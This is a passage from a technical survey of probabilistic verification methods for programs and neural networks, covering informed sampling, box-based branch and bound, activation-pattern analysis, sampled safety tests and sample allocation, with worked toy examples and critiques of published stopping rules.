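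*Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling* (Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2014) applied the combined estimate to ordinary programs. Its method relies on a counting step from *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser, 2012), which calculates the probability of a path by dividing the number of inputs that follow it by the number of possible inputs. For example, if a program classifies triangles by three side lengths between −1,000 and 1,000, then 1,000 of the 2,001³ possible inputs are equilateral triangles, so the equilateral path has a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

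Informed sampling repeats these steps:

1. Start at the top of the program's tree of paths. At each condition, count the inputs that would take each branch and choose a branch at random in proportion to the counts. Each path then comes up with its true probability.
2. Sample up to a fixed number of paths, such as 100, and estimate the share of correct runs.
3. If the estimate is not yet good enough, count the inputs on every sampled path exactly and record whether they succeed or fail.
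4. Subtract those counts from every condition along each path, and sample again from what is left.

The method stops when the combined estimate meets its target, or when no inputs are left and the answer is exact. If the user only wants to know whether the success rate is above some threshold, the method can also stop once the sound interval is entirely above or entirely below that threshold.

Filieri and colleagues illustrate this with a program that takes three whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and fails only when all three equal 500, which is one of 10⁹ possible inputs. The program first checks whether one of the numbers, x, is at most 50, then whether x is 500.

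| Branch | Inputs at the start | Inputs after one round of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 50 | 50 million | 50 million |
| x > 50 and x ≠ 500 | 949 million | 0 |
| x = 500 | 1 million | 1 million |

At the start, a sampled path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the x = 500 branch, which contains the failure. The first round will probably sample only the largest branch. Removing that branch leaves 51 million inputs, so the chance rises to 1 in 51. If the next round removes the inputs with x ≤ 50, every later path enters the x = 500 branch.

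Within that branch, the failure is still only one input in a million, but the same pruning works on the checks of y and z. The whole tree has only five paths, so the method reaches the failure after removing at most four. Filieri and colleagues report that 20,000 samples without pruning missed the failure.

### Results on NASA's abort software and other programs

The largest gain came on the Onboard Abort Executive, NASA software that handles aborts during a spacecraft's ascent. It has 1,400 lines and 36 inputs, and the question was how often it does not order an abort. The other programs were a component of the Mars rovers' flight software, an insertion sort, and a simulated robot crossing a windy grid. These are the running times for a tolerance of 0.001 and a confidence of 99%:

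| Program | Paths | Counting every path | Informed sampling, 100 per round | Informed sampling, 1,000 per round | Sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort software | 3,754 | 630 s | 42 s | 541 s | 317 s |
| Rover software | 122 | 100 s | 168 s | 211 s | Unfinished after 25,784 s |
| Insertion sort | 5,040 | 947 s | 1,944 s | 1,824 s | 307 s |
| Windy grid | 614 | 71 s | 7 s | 8 s | 1,859 s |

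In the abort software, a few paths account for almost all inputs, and the first 100 samples settled more than 99.8% of the inputs. Informed sampling was then 15 times faster than counting every path. With 1,000 samples per round, it lost most of that advantage and was slower than sampling alone, although Filieri and colleagues write that the number of samples per round did not seem to matter for this program.

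Counting every path was faster than informed sampling on the rover software and the insertion sort. The exact method may be even faster than the table shows, because Filieri and colleagues timed it by running informed sampling with one path per round. They say this usually takes longer than an ordinary exact analysis but needs less memory.

The gain also depends on the input distribution. When the abort software's thrust followed a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution, fewer of the inputs followed the usual paths. Informed sampling then took about 167 seconds to reach 99% confidence, even with a loose tolerance of 0.1.

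Two of the threshold tests gave wrong answers. Ordinary symbolic execution ran out of memory on a larger version of the rover software. On that version, the statistical test concluded after one round of 1,000 samples that the success rate was at least 0.35. With 100 samples per round, the method's sound upper limit fell below 0.35 after 15 rounds, which proved the earlier answer false.

The true success rate on the windy grid was 0.0041, but after 100 samples without a success the test wrongly concluded that it was below 0.0031. Filieri and colleagues attribute this to chance, but at that rate 100 samples contain no successes about two times in three. They had set the test's threshold so that wrong answers should occur at most once in 100,000 tests.

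Their test compares the settled part and the sampled part with the same threshold θ, then averages the two verdicts by size. It would be better to work out what the undecided parts must achieve. R is at least θ exactly when

μ_rest ≥ (θ − s) / (1 − f)

A tool such as PROVERO could then test the undecided parts against this new threshold. The claim is already proved if the threshold is zero or less, and already refuted if it is above 1.

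### The stopping rule

The rule for estimates has a similar flaw. Filieri and colleagues reason that an input in the settled part has a perfectly accurate estimate, with confidence 1, while an input in the sampled part has whatever confidence the sample provides. If the sampled part's confidence is 1 − δ_s, the average over all inputs is

f + (1 − f)(1 − δ_s)

Requiring this average to be at least 1 − δ gives

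δ_s ≤ δ / (1 − f)

As the settled share grows, the rule allows the sampled part a larger error probability but leaves its tolerance at ε. The average measures the chance that a randomly chosen input belongs to a part whose success rate the method has estimated within the tolerance. But R is a single number for the whole region, so its estimate is either within ε or not, and the settled part cannot make up for a bad sample.

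The error formula for the combined estimate leads to a different rule. The overall error is at most ε exactly when the sampled part's error is at most ε/(1 − f), so the tolerance should grow and the error probability should stay at δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives these sample sizes for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Settled share f | Published rule | Relaxed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
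| 0.5 | 14,979 | 4,612 |
| 0.9 | 6,932 | 185 |
| 0.95 | No requirement | 47 |

For most values of f, the published rule requires more samples than necessary. It becomes unsafe when f reaches the required confidence, because it then permits an error probability of 1 and any sample satisfies it. With f = 0.95, the combined estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05, five times the tolerance.

Suppose half the inputs in that undecided 5% fail. The method checks its stopping rule after every sample, so it can stop after one. With the paper's default settings, it then estimates the success rate of the undecided part as either 0.75 or 0.25 instead of 0.5. Either way, the combined estimate is off by 0.0125, which exceeds the tolerance every time despite the stated confidence of 95%.

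Filieri and colleagues' published results show the problem. They ran informed sampling eight times with a tolerance of 0.00001 and a confidence of 97.5% or 99%, on programs whose exact answers they knew. Six of the eight estimates were off by more than the tolerance. The worst, on the rover software, was off by about 0.000075. All the estimates with a tolerance of 0.001 were within it. On the abort software, the rule could cause little error because less than 0.2% of the inputs remained unsettled.

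The estimator itself probably contributed to the misses. It is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior assumption and updates it with the sample. The default prior acts like half a success and half a failure observed in advance, so after k successes in n samples the estimate is

μ̂_sampled = (k + 1/2) / (n + 1)

On average, this estimate differs from the true value by (1/2 − μ_rest)/(n + 1), so it is pulled towards one half, most strongly when the sample is small and the true rate is near 0 or 1. Filieri and colleagues call the combined estimator unbiased, by which they mean that its expected value converges to the true value. The usual definition requires the two to be equal at every sample size.

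For rare failures the pull is large in relative terms. Sampling alone gave the same success rate, 0.99958, for the abort software and the insertion sort, because it had seen no failures in either and the prior determined the answer. The abort software's true failure rate is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the estimate was about 23,000 times too high. This errs on the safe side, but it says almost nothing about the program. Using the plain share k/n removes the prior's bias, and a clean sample then needs an upper bound, which for a region whose settled parts are all safe is

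p ≤ (1 − f) ln(1/δ) / n

### qCORAL: boxes and stratified sampling

In practice, path counting requires linear constraints, because counters can't handle most others. *Compositional Solution Space Quantification for Probabilistic Software Analysis* (Borges, Filieri and colleagues, 2014) presents qCORAL, a tool for programs with sines, square roots and other nonlinear functions. It passes each path's constraints to a solver, which returns a set of boxes guaranteed to contain every solution. qCORAL then samples only inside the boxes and combines the results by stratified sampling.

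In their example, x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the constraints x ≤ −y and y ≤ x describe a triangle that fills a quarter of the square. Four boxes cover the triangle:

| Box | Share of the square | Estimated share of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Left corner | 0.0625 | 0.5012 |
| Middle of the base | 0.125 | 1 |
| Right corner | 0.0625 | 0.508 |
| Top | 0.125 | 0.4904 |

The weighted sum is 0.2494. The middle box lies entirely inside the triangle, and the boxes together cover 0.375 of the square, so they also give a sound interval from 0.125 to 0.375.

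Borges and colleagues' boxes reduce the variance of the estimate about eightfold compared with plain sampling. The variances they give, 0.19131 for plain sampling and 0.00586 for the boxes, differ 33-fold, but these are variances per sample. Plain sampling used all 10,000 samples while each box got 2,500, so the eightfold figure comes from dividing the first variance by 10,000 and the second by 2,500.

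Stratified sampling can't be worse than plain sampling if each part's number of samples is proportional to its size. The paper also states that this holds if every part gets the same number, but that isn't always true. If a region is split into parts of 99% and 1%, equal numbers waste half the samples on the small part, and the variance can nearly double.

The benefit on aerospace software depended on how well boxes fitted the constraints. These are the results with up to 100,000 samples:

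| Program | Standard error without boxes | Standard error with boxes | Time without boxes | Time with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft conflict detection | 0.00156 | 0.00002 | 5.7 s | 10.1 s |
| Aircraft turn calculation | 0.00116 | 0.00105 | 18.8 s | 16.8 s |
| Apollo lunar autopilot | 0.00160 | 0.00143 | 1,263 s | 1,583 s |

For conflict detection, the boxes reduced the standard error 78-fold in less than twice the time. For the Apollo autopilot, they gave no net gain because the variance fell by 20% while the time rose by 25%.

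The constraints from the Apollo software could be split into groups that share no variables. Estimating each group once and multiplying the results cut the time to 625 seconds and the standard error to 0.00089. The constraints from a typical neural network cannot be split this way, because every unit in a fully connected first layer combines all the input features.

Borges and colleagues also compared qCORAL with VolComp, a tool that returns intervals guaranteed to contain the true probability. In 12 of 20 tests, VolComp's interval was a single value to four decimal places, so a statistical estimate added nothing. But for a model of a tank controller, VolComp returned the interval from 0 to 1 after four seconds. qCORAL's estimate was far more informative in this case. After 821 seconds it returned 1.0001, which is impossible for a probability but close to the correct value.

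Having both proved and sampled results can also expose mistakes. In one test, Mathematica gave 0.2462, which was outside VolComp's interval of 0.2522 to 0.2800, while qCORAL's estimate of 0.2663 was inside it. Mathematica had warned that its calculation had not converged.

### From program paths to activation patterns

Converse and colleagues used a tool called SpaceScanner to explore neural networks path by path, treating each activation pattern as a path. The tool runs the network on concrete inputs, collects the constraints that describe each response, and skips inputs whose response it has already seen. It then measures the space that the constraints describe and returns a sound interval, which narrows as the tool explores more paths.

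The combined formula holds for both paths and patterns, but the gain depends on how much of the region each sampled pattern covers. In the abort software, 100 samples settled 99.8% of the inputs. If the 376,352 sets in StarV's aircraft query were equally large, settling 100 of them would cover less than 0.03% of the region, and covering 90% would require measuring about 339,000. Real patterns vary in size, so a given network may need fewer.

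To test whether pruning by pattern is worth trying, one can run the network on 1,000 random inputs from the region and record each activation pattern. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of the region covered by unseen patterns is the share of samples whose pattern occurred exactly once. If 20 samples have a pattern that no other sample shares, settling the patterns already seen would cover about 98% of the region. If all 1,000 do, settling them would cover almost none of it, and pruning by pattern is not worth trying.

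Each pattern is also harder to measure than a program path. A path in the abort software had about 60 constraints, while a pattern in a 300-unit network can have 300, one for each unit. Informed sampling uses the counter LattE, which failed even on simple formulas in VerQ2's tests.

Boxes avoid both problems because bound propagation can prove a box safe however many patterns it contains, and measuring a box takes no model counting. A network verifier can therefore use the same loop as informed sampling but remove proved boxes instead of paths. To sample what is left, it picks an undecided box with probability proportional to its size and draws an input uniformly from that box.

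The verifier should draw a fresh sample for the final estimate, as informed sampling does in each round. If it attempts proofs only where earlier samples found no failures, the old samples that remain in the undecided boxes overrepresent failures, and reusing them makes the network look worse than it is.

How much the proofs help depends on how large f becomes. If hours of proof settle only 1% of a region, they reduce the sampling error by about 1%, and plain sampling can achieve the same reduction with 2% more samples.

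## Dividing an input region into safe, unsafe and undecided parts

A proof helps a hybrid verifier only if it shows that a large share of the region is safe or unsafe, and that share depends on how the verifier divides the region. Most methods divide it into boxes, which are easy to measure, but some use the network's linear pieces. The methods also differ in the evidence they use to classify a part as safe. Most use a proof, which gives a sound interval for R. One classifies a part as safe if a sample from it contains no violations, which gives a statistical guarantee, and another relies on assumed probabilities, which give no guarantee.

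### Two rounds of splitting

Branch and bound is the standard way to divide an input region into parts that are proved safe or unsafe. The verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs in a box. If the bounds show that the correct class scores highest for every input, the box is safe, and if they show that it never does, the box is unsafe. Otherwise the box is undecided, and the verifier splits it into smaller boxes and computes bounds for each.

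Take a toy network with two features, x and y, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 4:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 5)

Class A always scores 1.75, and class B scores h₁ + h₂. B scores 0 at the original input, (2, 2), so A is the correct class. An input fails if B scores more than 1.75. The failing inputs fill 4.02 of the square's 16 units of area, so R is 0.749, but the verifier has to calculate R from bounds.

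The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which finds the range of each unit separately and adds the ranges. Over the whole square, h₁ is at most 4 and h₂ is at most 3, so B scores between 0 and 7. That settles nothing, so the verifier cuts the square into four:

| Part | Bounds on B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 2, y from 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| x from 0 to 2, y from 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 | Safe |
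| x from 2 to 4, y from 0 to 2 | 0 to 5 | Undecided |
| x from 2 to 4, y from 2 to 4 | 0 to 5 | Undecided |

In the second round, the verifier cuts each of the three undecided squares into four. Of the twelve small squares, three are safe and eight remain undecided. The remaining square, with x from 3 to 4 and y from 0 to 1, is unsafe because B scores at least 2 everywhere in it.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Sound interval for R |
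|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 to 1 |
| After round 1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.25 to 1 |
| After round 2 | 43.75% | 6.25% | 50% | 0.4375 to 0.9375 |
| Round 2 with linear bounds | 50% | 6.25% | 43.75% | 0.5 to 0.9375 |

The last row comes from a better kind of bound. In the square where x and y both run from 2 to 3, B never scores more than 1, so the square is safe. Interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 2 because it adds the highest h₁ and the highest h₂, although no single input reaches both. CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Both units' sums run from −1 to 1 in this square, and over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

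h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (x + y − 4)/2 = x − 1.5 ≤ 1.5

which is below 1.75 and proves the square safe. The seven squares still undecided all contain both correct and failing inputs, so no bound could settle them whole. Further cutting narrows the undecided band along the boundary between the classes but never removes it completely.

### Branch and bound on networks

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, built a verifier called PV on this loop. The user supplies a network, a property and a distribution under which the probability of a box is easy to calculate. PV bounds many boxes at once with CROWN, starting with the most probable, and adds the probability of each proved box to a running total for safe or unsafe inputs. It then splits each remaining box in half along one feature. It chooses the feature by testing every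 possible cut with interval arithmetic, which is fast, and keeping the one that seems likely to give the best bounds. The user can stop PV at any time and still have a sound interval.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the interval also converges to the true value as PV runs, provided that exact ties between classes have probability zero and that PV eventually cuts every feature. Their preferred rule for choosing which feature to cut doesn't ensure the second condition. A variant that periodically cuts the longest side does, and it performs about as well.

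They tested PV on three of the 300-unit ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The task was to find the share of inputs that violate a standard safety property. For comparison, they took the exact results of ProVe_SLR, a faster version of Marzari and colleagues' exact counter:

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after one hour | Exact value | Time for the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
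| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

PV ran on an old desktop without a graphics processor, while the exact counter ran on more powerful hardware. PV's interval narrows quickly at first, then slowly. For network 4-3, running PV 360 times longer made the interval only 4.4 times narrower.

PV stops once it has computed the interval, but a hybrid could then sample the undecided boxes. After ten seconds on network 4-3, these boxes fill 2.75% of the region, and slightly under half of the inputs in them fail, according to the exact count. One sample from these boxes then improves the estimate as much as 75 samples from the whole region, so running PV for ten seconds first gives a better estimate in the same total time if the user has even slightly more than ten seconds. At 40,000 inputs per second, one more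 second of sampling reduces the standard error to 0.007 percentage points. Running PV for the rest of the hour is worthwhile only for someone who needs a narrower sound interval.

PV was also faster than FairSquare, an older verifier for fairness questions. On networks with one or two hidden units, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. Boetius and colleagues then made a harder test from US census data to check whether small networks that predict income treat men and women alike. With ten hidden units and up to seven input variables, PV finished in less than 30 minutes. With eight variables, which allow 2.4 billion different inputs, it exceeded its one-hour limit. The fast program that Webb and colleagues used on a similarly small network could process that many inputs in under a minute, so exhaustive testing might have been the better method even here.

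Network size hardly affected PV's running time on the four-variable version of this task, even with 10,000 units in one layer. But the larger networks predicted income no better than the small ones, so the boundary between their classes may have been just as simple. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long PV would take on networks that need to be large to perform well.

PV also ignores rounding, which leaves the gap that Jia and Rinard exploited.

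### Using samples to choose the cuts

Halving a box takes no account of where the boundary lies. Li and colleagues use samples to find it, for networks whose inputs vary with Gaussian noise. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random inputs from that box. If some are safe and others unsafe, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary.
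3. Fit a regression tree to the inputs that remain. The tree divides the box with a series of questions such as "is x above 3.4?", so its leaves are smaller boxes, and it chooses the questions so that the scores within each leaf are similar.
4. Try to prove each leaf safe or unsafe with CROWN, and return the other leaves to the undecided list.

In the toy network, the boundary inside the square with x from 3 to 4 and y from 2 to 3 is the line x = 3.375. A tree fitted to enough samples would make its first cut near that line, whereas repeated halving reaches it only on the third cut. Placing a cut badly wastes time but can't make the interval wrong.

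The published rule for keeping inputs near the boundary sorts a batch by distance from the boundary and discards the input in position r with probability 1 − e^(−r). Taken literally, this keeps fewer than two inputs per batch on average, however large the batch. Since the method fills any shortfall with ordinary samples, the tree would be trained almost entirely on those. The program may rescale the positions first, but the formula does not include this step.

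Li and colleagues tested their method on nine ACAS Xu networks and compared it with ProbStar, the set-based method used in StarV. Their method's intervals were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute on a graphics processor. ProbStar's were 0.046 to 0.120 wide and took 145 to 747 seconds on ordinary processor cores, so part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware.

The new method proved more of the inputs safe than ProbStar did on all nine networks, but ProbStar proved more of them unsafe on eight. If both methods' intervals for the probability of safe behaviour are sound, their overlap is also sound and is narrower than either. For network 1-6, the new method's interval is 0.985 to 1 and ProbStar's is 0.934 to 0.997, so the overlap is 0.985 to 0.997.

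The result on network 1-6 also overstates the method's advantage, because Li and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on that network. Their interval there was 4.2 times narrower than ProbStar's. On the other eight networks, which they had not used for tuning, it was 1.1 to 2.6 times narrower.

They also compared the trees with a basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side, which did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. In a second test, on versions of the networks that used the smooth activation function tanh instead of ReLU, both methods had 30 minutes. The basic method left between 1.6% and 23% of the probability undecided, while the trees left between 1.4% and 7.8% and always finished early. Choosing the cuts clearly helps, but the experiments don't show that regression trees place cuts better than PV does, because they did not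 include the different rule PV uses to choose its cuts.

The intervals were much wider for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. The undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%, although ProbStar did worse in every case. Li and colleagues stopped splitting a box once its probability fell below 0.001, which keeps the interval sound but limits how narrow it can become. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still become unmanageable as inputs are added.

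### Following activation patterns

SpaceScanner, the tool by Converse and colleagues, avoids mixed boxes by taking whole activation patterns as its parts. The network is linear on all inputs that share a pattern, so the failing inputs within the pattern form a polytope, or a few of them, with flat sides. Measuring the pattern and its failures settles that part completely. The toy network has four patterns:

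| h₁ | h₂ | Share of the square | Failing inputs, as a share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 35.9% | 0% |
| on | off | 35.9% | 13.4% |
| off | on | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| on | on | 14.1% | 9.3% |

If the first random input turns h₁ on and leaves h₂ off, SpaceScanner measures the region with that pattern and decides 35.9% of the square. After measuring all four patterns, it gives the exact failure rate of 25.1%. Dividing the square into boxes can only approach that figure.

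With 300 hidden units, patterns lose this advantage. Boetius and colleagues repeated the SpaceScanner robustness study on one ACAS Xu network, with 25 starting inputs and five possible outputs for each. PV took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most, while the reported average for SpaceScanner was 33 minutes. The conference version, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), reports that solving times on several benchmarks fell from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

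The roughly hundredfold gain is impressive, especially since SpaceScanner had better hardware. But the two studies used different starting inputs because the original data is not public, and neither is SpaceScanner's code. Only two of the five features varied, by at most 5% of their range. Boxes work best when few features vary, so the ratio may not hold when all five do.

Much of the difficulty in SpaceScanner is measuring a pattern. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) instead used sampling to estimate the probability of six ACAS Xu patterns. Its sampler started from a single input found by the solver Z3 and gave better estimates than plain sampling or qCORAL with the same number of samples. Because these are only estimates, using them inside SpaceScanner would replace its sound interval with a statistical one.

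A verifier can also fix the sign of the sum in only some of the units. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on this sign, as the fastest yes/no verifiers do, instead of on the value of an input. Each split removes a source of looseness from the bounds, however many features there are. But the resulting parts are not boxes, and Boetius and colleagues avoided this kind of split because measuring such parts takes a lot of computation.

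### Keeping the linear bounds

For each box, CROWN finds a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes. An ordinary verifier checks only whether this bound is positive over the whole box. Preimage approximation keeps the part of the box where the bound is positive, which is a polytope containing only safe inputs, even if the box as a whole is undecided. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) collects many such polytopes from a subdivided region. A linear upper bound on the lead similarly gives polytopes of unsafe inputs where the bound is negative.

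In the toy network's square with x from 2 to 3 and y from 0 to 1, h₁ is always on and h₂ is always off, so A leads by exactly 1.75 − (x − y). The line x − y = 1.75 therefore divides the square into a safe 28% and an unsafe 72%, with nothing undecided. Each unit is likewise always on or always off in five of the seven squares that boxes left undecided after two rounds. Only the other two squares, 12.5% of the region, can still contain undecided inputs, down from 43.75%.

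The verifier then has to compute the volumes of polytopes instead of boxes. This is easy in two dimensions, but the computation needed grows quickly with the number of features. Sampling is faster, but it only estimates the share of the region that the polytopes cover, even though each polytope is certain to be safe.

### Finding unsafe parts

Proving a part unsafe is often harder than proving one safe, because a verifier can declare a box unsafe only if every input in it fails. In the tanh experiment, the basic branch and bound proved almost nothing unsafe on any of the nine networks. Li and colleagues' method proved 5.5% of the probability unsafe on one of them.

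In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) run attacks on an image, fit a part of the input region around the resulting failures, and shrink it until a verifier proves that every input inside it fails. The method works on image classifiers, and some of the parts contain about 10^573 misclassified images.

Even a number this large may be a tiny share of a perturbation region. In the region of 10^784 images mentioned earlier, the share would be 10^(−211), far too small to affect the upper limit on R. A single failure already proves that R is below 1, so the method is more useful for describing an attack that still works after small changes to the image. For networks with few inputs, the same procedure could noticeably enlarge the share proved unsafe, because the failures a sampler finds are good places to try such proofs.

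### Enclosing the failures and sampling inside

Mangal and colleagues planned in 2019 to look for the failures from the output side. Their property concerns pairs of nearby inputs whose outputs are too far apart, so they place two copies of the network side by side and treat each pair as a single input. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Start from all outputs that violate the property and work backwards through the layers, computing polyhedra certain to contain every violating pair.
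2. Draw samples inside each polyhedron by importance sampling, and estimate the probability of a violation there.
3. Add the estimates and compare the total with the permitted failure probability.

Everything outside the polyhedra is proved safe, so the sampler runs only inside them. For ordinary failures in the toy network, an exact backward step would give three polygons that cover 25.1% of the square, and every sample inside them would fail. The real method over-approximates, so its polyhedra also contain safe inputs, and the samples correct for this.

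This plan is the closest of these to the hybrid that estimates R by combining proved and sampled parts. But the algorithm returns yes or no by comparing an estimate with a threshold, without allowing for sampling error. An error bound on the estimates would turn the result into a statistical guarantee. The polyhedra must also not overlap, or the sum would count some failures twice.

The backward step is the greater obstacle. The number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of outputs, and grows again at each layer on the way back. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues wrote in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) that the earlier algorithm had never been implemented.

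Their new method, PROLIP, replaces the polyhedra with boxes and sampling with proof. It assumes that a second network, a generator, produces realistic inputs from a list of 100 normally distributed numbers. PROLIP takes a box of such lists and computes a second box that contains every input the generator could produce from it. It then finds an upper limit on how fast the classifier's output can change within that second box. If the limit is low enough, PROLIP adds the probability of the starting box, which is easy to calculate, to the proved share.

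PROLIP ran on generators and classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, but the results are discouraging for a method that has to add up boxes. Mangal and colleagues tried boxes that extended 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in each direction from five random centres. For the digit classifier, the limit was between 11 and 18 in the smallest boxes. It was 115 at both larger sizes, where local analysis gained nothing because the computed box of inputs had grown to cover everything the generator could produce.

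Even the largest boxes hold so little probability that no feasible number of them adds up to a useful share. A normally distributed number falls within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time, so all 100 numbers do so with a probability of about 10^(−110), and a box centred elsewhere is even less probable. For the larger photograph classifier, the limit exceeded 5 × 10¹⁴ even in the smallest boxes, which is far too loose to prove anything about robustness. The paper leaves open how to choose the boxes, and its experiments measured only the analysis of single boxes, not a complete search for a proof.

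### Boxes that pass a sampled test

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari et al., 2024) presents ε-ProVe, which samples inputs from each box instead of proving the box safe. It accepts a box as safe if every sampled input gives a safe output. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the pieces, stopping when they reach a minimum size. It only needs to run the network, so loose bounds are not a problem.

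The rule for samples without failures applies to each box separately, so 1,379 samples with no failures give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. A search that tests 10,000 boxes needs about 3,200 samples per box to keep 99.9% confidence across all of them, because each test adds a chance of error.

Accepted boxes are therefore only nearly safe, with high confidence. In the toy network, 3.1% of the square with x from 1 to 2 and y from 0 to 1 fails, but a test with only 50 samples would accept the square about one time in five. Even a correctly accepted box can contain failures, so with a minimum safe share of 99.5%, the method could never show that the failure rate of the whole region is below 0.5%.

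Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on the same three ACAS Xu networks as PV. In 20 to 65 seconds, it gave upper limits on the failure rate of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%, each with 99.9% confidence. These limits were two to five times the exact rates of 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.20%. After ten seconds, PV had tighter upper limits for two of the three networks, and PV's limits were sound. PV was both faster and tighter in 13 of a larger set of 36 comparisons.

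If only R is needed, plain sampling works better than ε-ProVe here. With 100,000 random inputs, the standard error for network 4-3 would be about 0.04 percentage points, and an approximate upper limit with 99.9% confidence would be about 1.55%. But ε-ProVe also locates the safe inputs, which plain sampling doesn't do. In a hybrid, ε-ProVe's boxes would be good candidates for a proof, but each would count as undecided until it was proved safe.

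### Assumed branch probabilities

Downing's 2023 plan also divides a network's behaviour into cases, but it assigns probabilities to them without measuring any part of the input region. If a unit's sum ranges from −1 to 2, the unit would be off (below zero) 33.3% of the time if the values were spread uniformly, and 16.3% of the time if they followed a bell curve centred on the range with a standard deviation of 0.17 times the range's length. The plan builds a tree of on/off cases, multiplies the probabilities along each branch, and computes a range for each output at the end. It then calculates the share of the space within each set of output ranges where the correct class scores highest. The tree grows exponentially with the number of units split, so the user can limit that number.

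Downing expected the bell curve to be more accurate, because each unit adds up several values. The toy network agrees for the unit h₂, which is off in 71.9% of the square. The uniform assumption gives 62.5%, and the bell curve gives 76.9%. The final estimates are less good:

| Method | Estimate of R |
|---|---|
| Output ranges without splitting | 0.25 |
| Splitting on both units, uniform assumption | 0.61 |
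| Splitting on both units, bell curve | 0.65 |
| True value | 0.749 |

Without splitting, B's score ranges from 0 to 7 and A's is 1.75, so A wins in a quarter of the range. Splitting improves the estimate a lot, but the best estimate is still off by 0.1, even though the tree contains every case that can occur. The remaining error, which the output doesn't show, comes from treating the scores within each case as evenly spread when most of B's scores are near the low end.

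Plain sampling on the toy network would reach a standard error of 0.014 with 1,000 runs, and its error bars would be valid. The ranges would be more useful for proving parts of the region safe, with samples replacing the assumed probabilities.

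## Deciding how much effort each part gets

A verifier that has divided a region into parts must choose whether to sample each one, try to prove it safe, split it again or leave it alone. A short formula gives the best division of samples among the parts. Choosing between sampling and proof is harder, because nobody knows in advance how long a proof will take or whether it will succeed.

### The allocation with the smallest error

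Written with each part's share w_i of the region, failure rate p_i and number of samples n_i, the variance of a stratified estimate is

Var = Σ w_i² p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i

One more sample in part i lowers this by about w_i² p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i². If the gain is larger in one part than in another, moving a sample there reduces the error, so at the best allocation the gain is the same in every part. Taking square roots gives

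n_i ∝ w_i √(p_i(1 − p_i))

With n samples in total, the standard error is then

SE = Σ w_i √(p_i(1 − p_i)) / √n

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It favours parts that are large and parts where failures and correct answers are mixed. If a sample from part i takes c_i units of time, the gain per unit of time has to be equal instead, which gives

n_i ∝ w_i √(p_i(1 − p_i) / c_i)

Running the network once takes the same time whichever part the input comes from. The c_i therefore differ mainly when some parts, such as thin polytopes, are hard to draw inputs from.

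As an illustration with invented numbers, take three parts that make up 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 of a region and have failure rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.3. The region's failure rate is 0.00309. With 10,000 samples, the results are:

| Method | Samples in each part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 9,000, 900 and 100 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| First part proved safe, the rest sampled uniformly | about 0, 9,000 and 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
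| First part proved safe, optimal allocation | 0, 3,830 and 6,170 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Plain sampling would need about 558,000 samples to match the last row.

The formula gives the first part no samples because its failure rate is zero, whether or not anyone has proved it. But only a proof justifies skipping the part, because without one the verifier doesn't know that the rate is zero. Suppose a verifier draws 1,000 pilot samples from the first part, sees no failures and skips the part from then on. If the true rate there is 0.001, a pilot of that size finds no failures 37% of the time. The final estimate then misses failures that make up 0.0009 of the region, which is 12 times the standard error it reports. Showing by sampling, with 99% confidence, that the first part adds less than one such standard error to the overall failure rate would take about 56,000 samples with no failures, more than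 five times the whole budget.

### Learning the failure rates while sampling

The formula needs the failure rates, which are what the verifier is trying to measure. One solution is to start with a rough sample and adjust. Borges, Filieri and colleagues, in *Iterative Distribution-Aware Sampling for Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (2015), did this for ordinary programs by extending their tool qCORAL. The new version spreads 50,000 samples evenly over all the subproblems, then adds batches of 1,000 or 10,000 by one of three rules:

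- The gradient rule divides each batch in proportion to how much one more sample in each subproblem would lower the overall variance.
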